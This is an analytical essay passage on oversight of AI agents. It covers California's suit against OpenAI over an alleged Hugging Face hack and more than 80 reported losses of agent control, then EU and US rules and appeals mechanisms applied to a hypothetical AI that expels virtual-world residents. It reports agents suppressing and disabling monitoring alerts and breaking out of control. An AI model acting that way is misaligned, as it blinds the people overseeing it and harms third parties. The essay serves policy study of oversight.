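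California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But "lost control" could cover anything from an agent that visited a forbidden web page to one that broke into a server. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

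OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Other labs have reported similar incidents, but that has little bearing on whether OpenAI misled anyone.

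The lawsuit also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta noted the company's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the managing AI could do the same, an operator with an excellent monitor might see no alerts and assume that nothing was wrong.

The state had less success getting answers to its own questions. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, in September. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. But if the state's account is right, a large company can delay an investigator who has legal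 powers almost as effectively as one who has none, at least until a judge intervenes.

California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made through misconduct. These remedies matter more than the penalties either way. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

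### Which rules would reach the managing AI

Suppose the AI expels a shopkeeper who lives in Portugal. Her house and shop disappear, and the log gives the reason as "coordinated fraud".

The AI Act has a rule that seems to fit her situation. *Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Recital 73* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that, where appropriate, such a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override. A separate permission server that limits how many people the AI can suspend would be one such constraint. Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

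Running a virtual world doesn't appear to be on that list. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the areas on it, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and elections. The category of essential services doesn't seem to cover virtual worlds either, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* explains it mainly in terms of benefits and services from public authorities. The human oversight requirement might apply if the shopkeeper worked for the operator and the AI ended her contract, or if the AI assessed her creditworthiness for a loan, but apparently not when the AI takes away her house.

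She could still complain to the AI Office through an online form, but she would have to give her name, and the complaint couldn't concern the duties of general-purpose model providers. The office might pass her complaint to a national authority, which could investigate the operator but wouldn't hear an appeal about her account. An engineer who knew why the AI had expelled her might have a better option. The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for people who work with the providers it supervises, and can ask them further questions without learning who they are. According to Mondaq, the office supervises an AI system directly if the same company built the system and the underlying model. Otherwise, national authorities usually supervise it.

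The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would help her more. It applies whether a person or an AI made the decision. Article 17 requires a service that hosts users' content to give reasons when it closes an account because the user posted something illegal or against its terms. The service has to state the facts, the rule it relied on, whether it used automated means and how to challenge the decision. "Coordinated fraud" alone would not be enough. But the operator might argue that the article doesn't apply because it expelled her for how she traded, not for anything she posted.

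If it does apply, she has six months to complain to the operator under Article 20. The operator can't rely on automation alone to decide the complaint, so a second copy of the managing AI couldn't reject it by itself. Under Article 21 she could then take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and it can't force the operator to reopen her account. She could also go to court, which can order the operator to reopen it.

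These two articles don't apply to small companies (fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets), presumably because legislators expected them to have small effects. But a world that an AI manages might have 100,000 residents and a staff of 20, so its operator could be exempt from the duty to have people hear complaints.

The Act also requires yearly independent audits, but only of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, 450 times as many as the virtual world has. Raji and colleagues criticised the draft of the law for defining an auditor as independent even though the platform chose and paid it. Under the final version, the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor cannot have sold it related services in the year before the audit or charge a fee that depends on the result.

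| Rule | Would it apply to the expulsion? | What the shopkeeper could get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | Only if the model's developer had broken them | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, human oversight | Probably not | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act, reasons | Probably, if the AI acted on something she posted | The facts and the rule behind the decision |
| Digital Services Act, complaint and outside dispute settlement | In the same cases, unless the operator is a small company | A review that involves people, then an outside opinion |
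| Digital Services Act, yearly audit | No | Nothing |

The Commission does enforce the Digital Services Act against large platforms. It opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images involving X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission ordered the shopping site AliExpress to submit a plan for complying with the Act by 20 October 2026 or risk recurring penalties. National regulators would deal with most smaller services, so the shopkeeper would depend on her regulator having time to deal with a world of 100,000 people.

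### What happened under an audit law and an appeals board

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since 2023 to employers that use software to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the software for bias, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the rule on audits, because the law applies only when software largely takes over the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its software does this, and can publish nothing if it decides the software doesn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

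The city agency in charge didn't check carefully either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

An operator could use the same gap. If a law required audits only where an AI makes the final decision, the operator could avoid them by hiring someone to click "confirm" on each expulsion and saying that a person decides. A safer law would base the audit duty on the effect on residents and cover any permanent expulsion, however the operator reached it.

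In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an appeals body called the Oversight Board. Its members are outside experts, whom Meta pays through a separate trust. They choose which appeals to hear, and Meta must follow their decisions on individual posts unless that would break the law. Their broader recommendations are only advice.

Meta's Oversight Board can make Meta follow its own rules. When Meta suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, the board upheld the suspension but found that Meta's rules didn't allow an indefinite one. It told Meta to set a proper penalty, and Meta chose two years. A managing AI that expelled people "until further notice" would benefit from the same correction.

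But the board hears very few cases. In 2022 it received almost 1.3 million appeals and issued 12 decisions, according to its annual report, and about three quarters of those decisions overturned Meta. If 400 expelled residents appealed with the same odds, the chance that the board would hear even one of them would be about 0.4%. The reversal rate is a poor guide to how often Meta is wrong, since the board looks for difficult and important cases. For most of its history the board reviewed posts but not closed accounts, so the shopkeeper's case wouldn't have qualified.

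Meta also decides what to bring to the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing these changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. The board can restore individual posts but has much less influence over the rules, which affect far more posts. Residents of the virtual world would have the same difficulty if their appeals body could reopen accounts but not question the AI's instructions.

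### Objections to public oversight, and replies

The public seems to want someone other than the companies to have authority over AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for a report published in 2025, and 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product thought to pose a risk of serious harm to the public. More than three quarters preferred the government or regulators to oversee AI safety, rather than companies alone. But a question that mentions serious harm and no drawbacks is easy to agree with, and neither result measures support for independent testing in particular.

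Regulators can also come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, even when inspectors don't take bribes. Economists call this regulatory capture. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. They also cite research showing that financial auditors do poorer work for clients who may buy other services from them. The evidence that replacing inspectors regularly helps is mixed, because a new inspector may need months to understand a complicated company.

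Politicians can also put pressure on regulators. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, according to Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. A president friendly with an AI company could now remove an official investigating it. But voters know whom to blame, which Caputo thinks is what the court wanted.

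Any regulator can be captured, which is a reason to let outsiders whom nobody appointed scrutinise the system too. The US government's standards agency tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. After a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, showed that this mattered, the agency measured it and found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Any researcher could help residents in a similar way if the operator published its expulsion statistics.

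Expertise is harder to get. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before its new powers began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new team at 38. That is about six times as many people as METR has at Anthropic alone, but they have to cover every provider in the EU market. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission plans 40 more positions and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

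Caputo suggests that AI could also help courts, legislators and the public examine technical records that only specialists can read now. For instance, it could point out the assumption an agency's conclusion depends on. The regulator should probably use a model from a different developer than the one that built the managing AI, to avoid shared blind spots.

Public bodies are also slow. California sued OpenAI 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and the managing AI would take 126 million actions in that time. Caputo describes a US air pollution rule that changed one number but took three years to make, and the agency processed 700,000 comments before issuing it. Part of the delay comes from procedures that an innocent operator would want, such as the right to answer an accusation, because they protect people from the regulator.

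A regulator works too slowly to supervise the AI's daily decisions, but it could require faster safeguards, such as keeping an expelled resident's house and shop intact until someone has heard her appeal. Five people could hear 400 appeals in a 40-hour week, at half an hour each. They would fall behind at once if the AI expelled 400 people every night, but the regulator would then have good reason to order the operator to stop the expulsions.

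The cost of inspection per resident depends mainly on how many residents share it. If inspecting a virtual world cost $300,000 a year, each resident would pay $3 in a world of 100,000 people. In a world of 1,000, each would pay $300, and the world would probably close. Regulators can reduce the burden by inspecting small operators only when complaints suggest a problem. This works reasonably well for nursing homes, where Raji and colleagues report that complaints predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about some problems, so a lack of complaints doesn't always mean that people are satisfied. Expelled residents can't use a complaints box inside the virtual world, so they would need one outside it.

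The last difficulty is that the residents live in many countries. The Digital Services Act protects people in the EU, wherever the operator is based. If 30% of the residents lived there, about 120 of the 400 expelled critics could demand reasons and an outside opinion. The other 280 would depend on their own countries' laws or the operator's goodwill. An operator that disliked the EU's rules could also stop admitting Europeans, who would then lose their homes. But an operator that had built an appeals procedure for 30% of its residents could offer it to everyone for little more than the cost of hearing the extra cases.
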